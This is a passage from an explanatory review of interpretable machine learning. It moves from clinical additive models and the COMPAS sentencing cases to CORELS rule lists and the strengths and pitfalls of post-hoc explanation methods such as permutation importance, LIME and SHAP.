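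Wang and colleagues built GAM Changer, a tool that lets doctors edit such curves on screen without writing code. In their main example, a physician corrected a model trained on 26,564 children to predict who should receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The temperature curve peaked at 96°F. There is no physiological reason for 96°F to be more dangerous than 95°F, so the physician replaced the peak with a straight line between the neighbouring points. The predicted risk also dipped between 103 and 104°F. The team thought doctors might have delayed treatment in that range to see whether fever medicine worked, which could have lowered the predicted risk because the model was trained on whether children received treatment. The physician flattened the dip and made the curve rise steadily from 104 to 105.5°F, explaining that "taking out unpredictable behaviors from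 a model to my mind is deeply safer."

GAM Changer recalculates accuracy after each edit, for all patients or for a chosen group, and keeps a record that lets users reverse any change. It also compares the patients whom an edit affects with everyone else. An edit to the risk of the very old, for example, affects more women than men. These checks help, but the tool measures accuracy on data with the same confounding. An edit that correctly removes the asthma effect could therefore lower the measured accuracy, and the doctor would have to accept the lower score. The same controls would let someone change a curve for a bad reason. An earlier paper on the tool, *GAM Changer* (2021), acknowledges that research is needed on how to audit and regulate model editing.

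### Explainable boosting machines

Microsoft Research developed this work into the explainable boosting machine, an additive model trained by boosting one feature at a time, and distributes it in the free software package InterpretML. Researchers have recently tried to show how uncertain each feature's curve is and how to make the models fairer.

Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, tackle the first problem. A curve is only an estimate, and the usual way to find its margin of error is to retrain the model many times on resampled data, which is slow and has little theory behind it. Their version changes how the trees combine. In round b, instead of adding the new tree to the old curve, the algorithm takes an average:

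new curve = ((b − 1)/b) × old curve + (λ/b) × new tree

Here λ sets the size of each step. Averaging shrinks the curves, so the algorithm scales them back up at the end. With this change, Fang and colleagues could prove that the curves settle on a known formula and that their errors follow a bell curve, provided the true relationship is additive. They can then calculate a confidence interval for each curve in a time that does not grow with the number of patients.

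Such an interval estimates how much a curve would change if someone collected new data in the same way and retrained the model. It would help a doctor decide whether the jump at 86 is noise, but it would not have exposed the asthma problem, because more records from the same hospitals would only have narrowed the interval around the same misleading value.

To make a model fairer, Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, tuned its training settings. The model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and they penalised any difference between the shares of men and women predicted to earn that much. The importance of sex fell from 0.4373 to 0.1403, moving it from fourth to tenth among the features, while the AUC stayed at about 0.93. Tuning for accuracy alone hardly changed the AUC but cut training time from about 240 seconds to 26. The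 fairness result is encouraging, but the lower importance of sex doesn't by itself establish that men and women get more equal predictions, since other features can act as proxies for sex.

### When features overlap

Overlapping features are the most serious weakness of additive models, because the data may not determine how to divide an effect between them. Suppose two features always occur together and jointly lower the log odds by 0.30. Curves that contribute −0.30 and 0 make the same predictions as curves that contribute −0.15 each, or +0.20 and −0.50. In the last case, a doctor who looked only at the first feature would see it raising risk, as expected, and would miss that the two features together lower it.

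Cycling through the features in small steps reduces this problem, according to Liyanage and Thayasivam, because no feature absorbs a shared effect first. But an evenly shared effect can also be harder to notice. If three overlapping features each carried −0.10 of the asthma effect, all three might look like noise, and deleting one would leave two thirds of the faulty effect in place.

The readmission model scores overlapping counts separately. One patient with a 93% predicted chance of returning had been an inpatient 40 times in all, including 19 times in the past year, 10 in the past six months and 4 in the past three. Every stay in the past three months is included in all four counts. The model gives the counts 0.31, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.21 points. Together they triple the odds of readmission, but the way the points are divided among them means little. A patient who successfully disputed one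 count would need the hospital to correct the others too.

The pneumonia data have the same problem with asthma itself. Another feature counts the patient's diseases besides pneumonia, including asthma. Asthmatics are also likely to wheeze, and wheezing has its own curve. Deleting the asthma term leaves in place any part of the intensive-care effect that these other curves absorbed. Removing asthma from the data and retraining would probably be worse. Caruana and colleagues note that removing a feature changes the curves of features correlated with it, so wheezing could absorb more of the effect. It is safer to keep asthma in during training, so that its curve captures as much of the effect as possible, and then delete that curve.

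A fuller remedy would need different data. The 1997 team planned to use records of patients treated at home as well as in hospital, and to predict each patient's outcome under both kinds of care. That would address the cause directly, but few asthmatics may have stayed at home, and those who did were probably the least ill.

### Faults that look right

The asthma rule was easy to catch because it contradicted something every doctor knows. Confounding that pushes a curve in the expected direction is much harder to spot. In the pneumonia model, cancer sharply raises the predicted risk of death, which the paper describes as unsurprising. If doctors had treated some terminally ill patients less aggressively, the curve would be too high but look just as sensible.

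Clinicians may also "correct" a pattern that is real. A dip in a curve can be noise, the effect of a treatment or a fact about the disease that nobody has described yet, and the three can look the same. So whoever reviews the model needs the right knowledge, enough time to examine 56 graphs and the willingness to leave unexpected patterns unchanged until someone has investigated them.

### Would a post-hoc method have found it?

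The asthma finding came from readable rules, and the pneumonia researchers inferred that the neural network shared the error. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead cites it as the error of a black-box model. The review also suggests that a post-hoc method could have found the error in the network. One such method, SHAP, divides the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction among the features. In an example with heart disease data, the type of chest pain lowered one patient's predicted risk by 0.15, and a feature of the heart tracing raised it by 0.14. A chart of these contributions for every patient would probably have shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk. A ranking of features by importance would not have helped, because it does not show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction.

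The 1990s team could have checked the network without SHAP, which dates from 2017. They could have changed asthma from "no" to "yes" in each test record and watched the predicted risk fall. They could have run a similar check on all 46 features, as a partial dependence plot now does. This weakens the argument that they had no way of knowing what the network had learned.

An average over all patients could hide a dangerous rule in a neural network, because a network can combine any number of features. For example, it might lower the predicted risk for asthmatics only if they are over 70 and breathing normally. The additive model uses features only singly or in pairs, and each of these effects has its own graph, so its 56 graphs show the whole model. The additive model is also easier to repair. A doctor who deletes the asthma curve knows exactly how far each patient's score will move. Retraining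 a network to remove the same fault may change its other predictions, so an engineer has to check all of them again.

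## COMPAS: a secret risk score and a short list of rules

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), treats the formula as a trade secret. Defendants with high scores and their judges therefore cannot find mistakes by reading the weights, as the pneumonia team could when it corrected its regression.

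*Understanding risk with FOTRES?* describes the core version of COMPAS, in which defendants answer 137 questions after arrest, including whether their parents ever went to prison and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. COMPAS turns the answers into scores from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 counts as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Agencies had used it to assess more than a million people by 2018, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Probation and parole officers were the first to use such tools, for planning supervision and treatment. Judges later began to see the scores at sentencing.

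COMPAS seems to be opaque only because it is secret. Rudin (2018), in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions*, notes that experts designed the formula without machine learning and that, judging by its documentation, people could read it if the company published it. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, also attribute its opacity to restricted access rather than complexity. Outsiders disagree about what drives the scores. According to Northpointe's guide, they rest largely on criminal history, but Rudin doubts that COMPAS depends on it heavily.

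### The sentencing of Eric Loomis

The best-known ruling on the score is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report for his sentencing hearing included COMPAS bar charts showing him at high risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The report also included a warning that risk scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone goes to prison.

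The prosecutor cited the scores anyway. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment. Loomis received six years of confinement followed by five of supervision.

Loomis argued on appeal that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he could not test the accuracy of a secret score. The justices replied that he had seen the same report as the judge. It listed 21 questions about his history and their answers, one of which was that he had 12 earlier arrests, and he could have corrected any wrong answers. But he could check only the inputs, not the calculation. If he had proved that he had 10 earlier arrests instead of 12, nobody in the courtroom could have said whether his score would change.

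Loomis also objected to the use of gender. He believed that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared each person with others of the same sex. The two sides could not settle which was true because how COMPAS worked was secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court decided that the answer didn't matter, since taking gender into account made the scores more accurate and Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender.

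Finally, he argued that a sentence based on COMPAS is not individualized because COMPAS describes groups. The justices accepted that the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual. They said a judge could still consider the scores along with other evidence.

### Warnings in place of disclosure

All seven justices upheld the sentence, but they restricted how judges may use the score. Judges may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the determining factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision. They must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report that includes a COMPAS score must warn the judge that:

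- the company has kept the weighting of factors secret;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not individuals;
- some studies have asked whether the scores rate minority offenders too high;
- nobody has yet checked the tool on a Wisconsin population, and such tools need constant monitoring;
- COMPAS was not developed for sentencing.

The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) notes that the developer himself had said the last of these.

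The warnings advise judges to be careful with the scores but don't explain how. For example, a judge who reads that the scores may be too high for minority offenders doesn't learn how many points to take off, or whether a particular defendant's score is too high. The legal scholar Christopher Slobogin told ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, that a high score will still make a minimum sentence much less likely, other things being equal.

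The restrictions are also hard to enforce. The trial judge said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the justices concluded that he had given it little or no weight. On that reasoning, a defendant would struggle to win an appeal unless the judge admitted that the score mattered.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. At the hearing, the justices repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had also turned down Northpointe's offer to file a brief, over the objection of Abrahamson, who wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get." The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 26 June 2017, as SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* records.

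### Houston's teachers and the right to check a score

By then a federal judge in the Southern District of Texas had taken a stricter view of secret scores in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). Houston's school district rated its teachers with software from the company SAS. The software compared the growth in a teacher's students' test scores with the state average and divided the difference by its standard error. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

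SAS did not show its algorithm to the teachers or the district, and the district did not audit the results. An expert for the teachers had far more access to the code than any teacher would get and still could not reproduce the scores. The judge compared the case with one from 1982, in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over a drug test after the laboratory had destroyed their urine samples. The appeals court had held that the controllers were entitled to test the samples themselves. The Texas judge decided that teachers were likewise entitled to test their scores, and noted that scores of −2.01 and −1.99 led to different ratings although the difference was meaningless.

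The district admitted that correcting one teacher's data meant rerunning the analysis for everyone, which would cost money and might change other teachers' scores. A teacher would therefore have needed both the formula and the data behind every score to verify her own. By contrast, a loan applicant can verify the points score in the first section with only the table and her own figures.

The judge allowed the teachers' claim that the procedure was unfair to go to trial, but he did not finally rule that Houston had violated their rights. He rejected their other claims, including the claim that the scores were an irrational measure of teaching. In his view the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". The teachers still had a case because they could not check their scores, even though they had lost the argument that the scores were poor.

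The district settled that October without a trial, as Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*. According to the teachers' union AFT, the district promised not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores they could not independently test or challenge.

The two rulings differ partly because of the facts. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas cited Loomis as a case in which the score had not decided the outcome. The Houston school district said the same of its own scores, but the judge did not believe it, given the district's target for removing teachers. The courts also set different requirements for what a person must be able to check. The Wisconsin court accepted access to the answers that went into the score, while the Texas court required that teachers be able to verify the result. The Texas judge would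 have kept the trade secrets protected and overturned the policy of basing dismissals on them.

### How CORELS finds the best list

A court could avoid this conflict if a public model predicted as well as the secret one. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, looked for such a model. They used records that ProPublica had collected on people who received a COMPAS score before trial in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The records of 6,907 people were complete, and 46% of them faced a new charge within two years. Their algorithm, CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), found this list:

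| Step | If the person is | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | aged 18–20 and male | rearrest |
| 2 | otherwise, aged 21–23 with 2 or 3 prior offences | rearrest |
| 3 | otherwise, someone with more than 3 prior offences | rearrest |
| 4 | anyone else | no rearrest |

The first rule that fits a person decides the prediction. The list predicts that a 20-year-old man with no record will reoffend, and that prediction changes when he turns 21. Many people would think this unfair, but they can at least see the rule and object to it, whereas Loomis could not find out how COMPAS used his sex.

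CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

R = share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

Here λ is a small penalty that keeps the list short. If λ is 0.005, an extra rule must reduce the error rate by at least half a percentage point to be worth adding. Most older methods add one rule at a time and never revise earlier choices, so nobody knows how far the result is from the best possible list. Trying every list would take too long. The researchers' program built about 122 candidate conditions from the data, which makes about 1.8 million possible lists of three rules and 211 million of four.

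CORELS avoids most of that work with a method called branch and bound. It builds lists from the top down and calculates a lower bound for each unfinished list:

b = share of people the rules so far have misclassified + λ × number of rules so far

Later rules cannot repair these errors, because the first rule that fits a person determines the prediction for that person, so no way of completing the list can bring R below b. Suppose the best list found so far has three rules and misclassifies 34% of people, so that R is 0.355. An unfinished list of two rules that has already misclassified 35% has a bound b of 0.36. Because this is higher than 0.355, CORELS drops the list, along with the 1.7 million lists of up to five rules that begin with the same two.

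CORELS narrows the search further by rejecting any rule that decides less than a fraction λ of the cases, or about 31 people here. If several unfinished lists contain the same conditions in a different order, it keeps only the best order. It also counts people who have identical features but different outcomes, since every possible list must be wrong about some of them. When no unfinished list remains, the best one found is provably optimal. CORELS generally finds that list within seconds and needs about ten minutes to prove that no other list is better.

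The proof covers only the training records, the candidate conditions and the chosen penalty. It doesn't guarantee that the list is fair or that it will work on future defendants.

### Two features, 137 features and the public

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, predicted reoffending with a simple linear model that used only age and number of prior convictions. It performed nearly the same as COMPAS. They also asked 400 people recruited online to judge 50 cases each, based on short descriptions of real Broward County defendants. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated that experiment and extended it to other data.

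| Study | Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Angelino and colleagues | CORELS rule lists | 66.5% |
| | COMPAS | 66.0% |
| Dressel and Farid | Members of the public | 62% |
| | COMPAS | 65% |
| Lin and colleagues | Members of the public | 64% |
| | COMPAS | 65% |
| | Logistic regression | 68% |

The rule lists' half-point lead is negligible, because it amounts to three or four people in a test set of about 690. All these figures are also low, considering that someone who predicted "no rearrest" for everybody in the Broward records would be right 54% of the time.

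The comparison with the public is weaker evidence against COMPAS than it looks. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues argue in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that the experiment gave people an unfair advantage. The descriptions contained only facts that predict reoffending, and participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. Judges must pick the relevant facts out of thick files and rarely learn what happened to the defendant.

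Lin and colleagues confirmed that such conditions matter. When they asked people to predict which defendants would be rearrested for a violent crime, as only 11% were, people were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, the same as a rule predicting that nobody would be rearrested.

The same study suggests that two features are not always enough. For two groups of offenders outside Florida, the researchers had ten more facts about each person, such as employment and drug use. The extra facts helped their regression rank people by risk but hardly helped the human participants. In one group, the half that the regression rated riskiest contained 80% of those who went back to prison, against 58% for the half that the participants rated riskiest. Even with the extra facts, the regression was still a model that people can read.

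The Broward County results leave open whether some opaque model could do better than the short rule lists. Matching COMPAS is a modest achievement, since experts wrote its formula by hand. Angelino and colleagues also tested random forests and other machine-learning methods and found no significant difference from the rule lists, but they gave most of them only 13 yes-or-no features about age, sex and criminal history. Even a large forest can do little with so few facts. A fairer conclusion is that the 137 questions did not improve predictions enough to justify asking them. They also create more chances for error. Rudin reports that typing mistakes are common in COMPAS calculations and have sometimes affected bail decisions.

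### The Rashomon set

The Broward results fit Rudin's general argument that an interpretable model probably exists among the many that predict about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this effect after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. If L(f) is the error rate of a model f, and f* is the best model of a given kind, the Rashomon set contains every model of that kind for which

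L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

The tolerance ε is the loss of accuracy that someone is willing to accept.

The argument starts from noise in the data. Of two 24-year-old men with identical records, one may be rearrested and the other not, and a model given only their records must be wrong about one of them. Apart from these unavoidable errors, the features may contain only a rough pattern, for example that young people and people with long records are rearrested more often. Many different formulas can capture a rough pattern, and the more that do, the more likely it is that one is short enough to read.

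This works only if the features already mean something. A short list can use "more than three prior offences", but no short list of conditions on single pixels will recognise a tumour. It also requires finding the simple model, which is a hard computing problem. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) extends CORELS to find the whole Rashomon set rather than only the best list. In principle, this takes one change to the search, dropping an unfinished list only when its bound exceeds the best R by more than the tolerance.

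Even under those conditions, the argument makes a simple model likely but not certain. A Rashomon set could be enormous and still contain only large forests that differ in small details. Models can also seem equally good because the test set is too small to separate them. With about 690 test cases, an accuracy of 66% has a standard error of roughly 1.8 percentage points, so the test might not detect that a rule list is one point less accurate than a forest. Over a million assessments, that one point would mean 10,000 more wrong predictions. Models with the same overall accuracy may also differ in how well they predict for women or older people.

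For these reasons, the argument is a good reason to search for an interpretable model, but developers still need to do the search to find out whether an accurate one exists. A developer who has run CORELS or a similar method and found nothing close to the opaque model's accuracy has evidence that this problem is an exception.

### One person, two equally good lists

Developers benefit from having many good models to choose from, but a person's prediction can then depend on which one they choose. Angelino and colleagues ran CORELS ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the records each time. In seven runs it produced a list much like the one above, which predicted rearrest for people aged 21–22 with two or three prior offences. In the other three runs the list had an extra rule that did the same for people aged 23–25. Whether the list predicted rearrest for a 24-year-old man with two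 prior offences therefore depended on which records the team had left out. Researchers call such disagreement between equally good models predictive multiplicity.

Overall accuracy doesn't show which list is right about him. When two yes-or-no predictions differ, exactly one is wrong, so two models that make the same number of errors are each right about half of the people they disagree on. Two models that are each wrong about 33.5% of people could in theory disagree about 67% of people, if they were never wrong about the same person. The CORELS lists disagree about far fewer because most of their rules are the same.

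Publishing the list doesn't make the choice less arbitrary for the 24-year-old man, but it lets him see that he falls under a rule that other good lists lack, and he might use that to contest the decision. A court could also compute the Rashomon set (all the lists that are about as accurate as the best one) and treat anyone the lists disagree about as undecided. With a single secret score, nobody outside the company can identify those people.

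### Training an imitation

CORELS learned its rules from what happened to people, not from their COMPAS scores, so its list is an alternative to COMPAS and doesn't explain how COMPAS works. A surrogate model is meant to explain an opaque model. To build one, a developer runs a set of cases through the opaque model, records its outputs, and trains a simple model, such as a short decision tree or a regression, to predict those outputs instead of the real outcomes. LIME trains a local surrogate, which imitates the opaque model only around a single case.

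The developer then measures fidelity on cases kept out of training. For yes-or-no predictions, fidelity is usually the share of cases in which the surrogate and the opaque model agree. It doesn't measure how often either is right, so a surrogate can have 95% fidelity to a model that is wrong a third of the time.

A high average can also conceal a group for whom the surrogate is nearly useless. Suppose a surrogate agrees with a risk score for 950 of 1,000 defendants:

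| Group | People | Agreement | Cases that agree | Cases that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of defendants | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| Everyone else | 900 | 98.9% | 890 | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 95% | 950 | 50 |

Four fifths of the disagreements involve a tenth of the people. If that tenth consists of women, or of people with no prior offences, a lawyer who relies on the surrogate will misinform two in five of those clients, even though the published fidelity is 95%. Reporting fidelity separately for each group would reveal the problem only if the developer thinks of the right groups.

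An opaque model's owner can pick a convenient surrogate too. *Fairwashing* (2019), named after the practice of making an unfair model look fair, describes a way to list candidate surrogates. The program uses CORELS to find the best rule list, then searches again with one of that list's conditions excluded, and repeats this for each condition. A company could use this procedure to find a faithful surrogate that doesn't mention an embarrassing feature.

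### What an imitation can show about race

A surrogate model may make the same prediction as the original in every case and still use different features. This possibility is central to the argument over ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS.

ProPublica needed no surrogate for part of that investigation. It compared the scores of more than 10,000 people in Broward County with whether they reoffended. According to *Algorithmic fairness*, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been scored as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were almost twice as likely as black defendants to have been rated low risk. Anyone with the scores and outcomes can check this without knowing the formula.

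ProPublica also fitted a regression that predicted COMPAS scores from race, age, criminal history and a few other facts, and found that race had an effect. Rudin warns against assuming that a model that imitates the scores shows how COMPAS calculates them. Most models of reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Because both correlate with race, an imitation could reproduce the scores fairly well with a rule like "high risk because black". Rudin thinks this may be the main flaw that criminologists found in ProPublica's analysis. The objection is weaker because ProPublica's regression did include age and criminal history, but it lacked most of the 137 answers, and race could have stood in for any of the missing ones.

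The regression can therefore show that black and white defendants with similar recorded facts received different scores, which matters to anyone concerned about discrimination, whatever the cause. Researchers would need the formula to determine whether COMPAS uses race, or which question to remove to narrow the gap.

Angelino and colleagues' results suggest that COMPAS could produce racial disparities without using race. Their own rule lists do not use race, yet they wrongly flagged black defendants more often than white ones, to much the same extent as COMPAS. Black defendants in the data were younger and had more earlier crimes (4.4 on average, against 2.6 for white defendants), so rules about age and criminal record affected them more.

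Holsinger and colleagues argue that such gaps are unavoidable if a score means the same thing for both groups and one group is rearrested more often. In an invented example with 1,000 people in each group, 65% of those flagged as high risk and 35% of the rest are later rearrested, whichever group they belong to:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 500 | 440 |
| Flagged as high risk | 500 | 300 |
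| Flagged but not rearrested | 175 | 105 |
| Share of people not rearrested who had a flag | 35% | 19% |
| Share of people rearrested who had no flag | 35% | 56% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, yet harmless people in Group A are almost twice as likely to be flagged. The gap by itself therefore doesn't prove that the score is biased. But this argument doesn't help the 175 people in Group A, and it depends on rearrest being a fair measure of crime. Dressel and Farid point out that black people are almost four times as likely as white people to be arrested for drug offences. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, a score can predict arrests equally well for both groups and still exaggerate how much crime one of them commits. The CORELS list would have the same fault, since it was trained on the same arrest data.

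## What feature importance methods recover from an opaque model

ProPublica had COMPAS scores but could not run the program, so it could only imitate it. Anyone who can run an opaque model can experiment on it by changing a fact in someone's record and seeing how much the output changes. Feature importance methods repeat that experiment thousands of times and summarize the results as a number or a curve for each feature. They rely on records of people who do not exist, and they differ in how they construct those records and what they average. These choices can change which feature is identified as the main reason an applicant was rejected, but the applicant rarely sees them.

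### Shuffling one column

Permutation importance measures how much a model's performance depends on a feature. The analyst takes test records with known outcomes, shuffles one column so that each person gets someone else's value, and runs the model again. If accuracy falls from 70% to 61% after shuffling prior arrests, and to 68% after shuffling age, prior arrests have an importance of 9 percentage points and age has an importance of 2.

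These figures are global, so they don't describe any particular defendant. They also apply to only one model, and the ICO points out that other models in the Rashomon set may rely on very different features.

When features overlap, shuffling one of them creates impossible records. In the hospital readmission model, shuffling the count of stays in the past year produces records with four stays in the past three months and none in the past year. The training data contained no such records, so the model's output for them means little. According to *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019), random forests and neural networks predict poorly on such records, so permutation importance exaggerates the importance of correlated features. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) proposes restricted shuffles that keep the altered records close to ones that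 could occur, and reports that these shuffles identify the important features far better.

### Average and individual curves

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output changes with one feature. The analyst sets that feature to the same value v for everyone in the data, leaves their other features alone, and averages the outputs:

PD(v) = (1/n) Σ f(v, other features of person i)

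Here f is the model and n is the number of people. Repeating the calculation for many values of v gives the partial dependence curve. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve is calculated the same way but for one person, so the partial dependence curve is the average of everyone's ICE curves.

A partial dependence curve shows an average prediction, which can hide opposite effects. Suppose that lengthening a loan from two years to five cuts the predicted risk of salaried applicants from 35% to 25% and raises that of self-employed applicants from 25% to 35%. If the two groups are equally large, the curve is flat at 30%. A self-employed applicant who saw only that curve would conclude that loan length made no difference. Her individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve would show that the shorter loan lowers her predicted risk by ten percentage points.

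The ICO suggests using partial dependence plots to check that a model's output moves in only one direction as an input increases, which is what the housing council needed for overcrowding. But these plots show an average, which can rise even when the output falls for some households, so the council would also have to look at the ICE curves.

Both kinds of curve have the same problem with correlated features as shuffling does. To find the average risk at age 20, the analyst sets everyone's age to 20, including that of a 60-year-old with 35 years of credit history. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) illustrates the problem with 200 points scattered closely around a diagonal line. Computing partial dependence at a single value means running the model along a vertical line, most of which is far from any data. Averaging the model's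 outputs for real 20-year-olds would avoid creating impossible applicants, but it would mix the effect of age with the effects of everything else that differs between younger and older applicants.

Apley proposes accumulated local effects (ALE) to avoid both problems. The analyst divides the feature into intervals, such as ages 20 to 25 and 25 to 30. For each applicant aged 20 to 25, the analyst runs the model twice, with the age set to 20 and then to 25 and everything else unchanged, and averages the differences. Adding up the average differences interval by interval gives the curve:

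ALE(v) = Σ average of [f(upper edge, rest) − f(lower edge, rest)] − constant

The sum covers all intervals up to v, and the constant shifts the curve so that it averages zero. The calculation keeps each person close to their real age, so it never treats a 60-year-old as a 20-year-old. The analyst has to choose the intervals, and the ICO warns that narrow ones can make the estimates unstable and that wide ones blur the model's behaviour.

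### A line or a rule around one person

LIME, the local surrogate method, fits a linear formula to the model's outputs for records similar to one person's. It makes perhaps a thousand altered copies of her record, runs the model on each, and fits a regression to the outputs, giving the most weight to the copies most like her record. Each coefficient is a slope, and multiplying it by the difference between her value and the average value gives that feature's contribution to her result.

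LIME works if the model is roughly linear near the person whose result is being explained, and someone has to decide how wide that neighbourhood is. Suppose a model's predicted risk drops by 20 points at an income of £25,000 and is otherwise flat in income. For someone earning £20,000, a neighbourhood of £1,000 either way doesn't include the drop, so LIME gives income no weight, although earning £5,000 more would lower her risk by 20 points. A neighbourhood of £10,000 either way includes the drop, and income may become the main factor. The ICO warns that small changes to the neighbourhood's size can produce very different explanations. Sensitivity analysis often uses the gradient, the slope of the output in each feature at the person's exact position. In this example, the gradient for income would be zero for almost everyone.

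LIME's creators later proposed anchors, which replace its linear approximation with a rule such as "savings under £500 and a missed payment this year". An anchor's coverage is the share of people who satisfy the rule, and its precision is the share of those people who get the same decision as the applicant. An anchor with 100% precision is a complete and true reason, like "at least four bad past trades" in Rudin's loan model. If the precision is 95%, one in twenty people who satisfy the rule gets the loan anyway, and the anchor does not show how those people differ from the rest.

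### Sharing out one prediction

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows its way of dividing up a prediction from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to split a team's winnings among its members. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, describe the calculation as adding the features one at a time in random order. Each feature's contribution is the change in output when it joins, averaged over all possible orders. For d features, the contribution of feature j is

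φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of features that leaves out j. The value v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest come from a reference population.

Take a lender that refuses everyone who has both feature A, a missed payment in the past year, and feature B, less than two years at their current address. Everyone else gets the loan. In the reference population, 20% of people have A and 60% have B, independently of each other. The applicant has both. Counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0, the average outputs are:

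| Features fixed at the applicant's values | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.12 |
| A | 0.60 |
| B | 0.20 |
| A and B | 1.00 |

With nothing fixed, the average is the refusal rate in the population, 0.2 × 0.6. With A fixed, the lender refuses whenever the reference person has B, which is 60% of the time. The two possible orders then give:

| Order | Change when A joins | Change when B joins |
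|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.60 − 0.12 = 0.48 | 1.00 − 0.60 = 0.40 |
| B, then A | 1.00 − 0.20 = 0.80 | 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.08 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.24 |

The contributions add up to 0.88, the difference between her output of 1 and the average of 0.12. Her missed payment looks more than twice as important as her address, although the rule treats them alike and she would have got the loan if either one had been absent. If 60% of the population had missed a payment and 20% had moved recently, her address would contribute 0.64 and her missed payment 0.24, so her main reason would be different even though she and the model were the same.

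### Choosing the comparison

A defender of SHAP could reply that the first ranking correctly identifies what sets her apart from other applicants, since missed payments were rarer than recent moves. Merrick and Taly recommend reading the contributions as a contrast between one person and a chosen reference group. If the lender compares her only with approved applicants who had also missed a payment, her missed payment contributes 0 and her address contributes 1. That would be the right answer if she wanted to know why a colleague with the same missed payment got the loan. An applicant can interpret the numbers only if she knows which group the lender used.

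When features are correlated, the analyst must also decide whether the invented people should respect the correlation. Merrick and Taly imagine a removal firm whose model hires every man and no woman. Men make up 90% of its applicants, and all the good lifters are men. KernelSHAP, a common version of the method, fills in the missing features without regard to the fixed ones. For a man who lifts well, it attributes 0.10 to his sex and nothing to his lifting, which matches how the model works. The conditional version fills in the missing features only from people who share the fixed ones. Since everyone who lifts well is a man, this version attributes 0.05 to each feature. Someone investigating sex discrimination would then see half the attribution go to a feature that the model ignores.

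KernelSHAP gets its better answer by running the model on women who lift well, although there are no such women in the data. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) notes that the two approaches often give drastically different results when features are highly correlated, and that both have serious shortcomings.

SHAP can still expose discrimination. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses a loan example in which the chance of approval is 90% for men with good credit, 18% for women with good credit, 4.5% for men with bad credit and zero for women with bad credit. If the four groups are the same size, then by the Shapley formula, a woman with good credit has 0.28 added to her probability of refusal by her gender and 0.17 subtracted by her credit record, so she would have good grounds to contest a refusal.

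### Conflicting methods

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always applied several explanation methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The team also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

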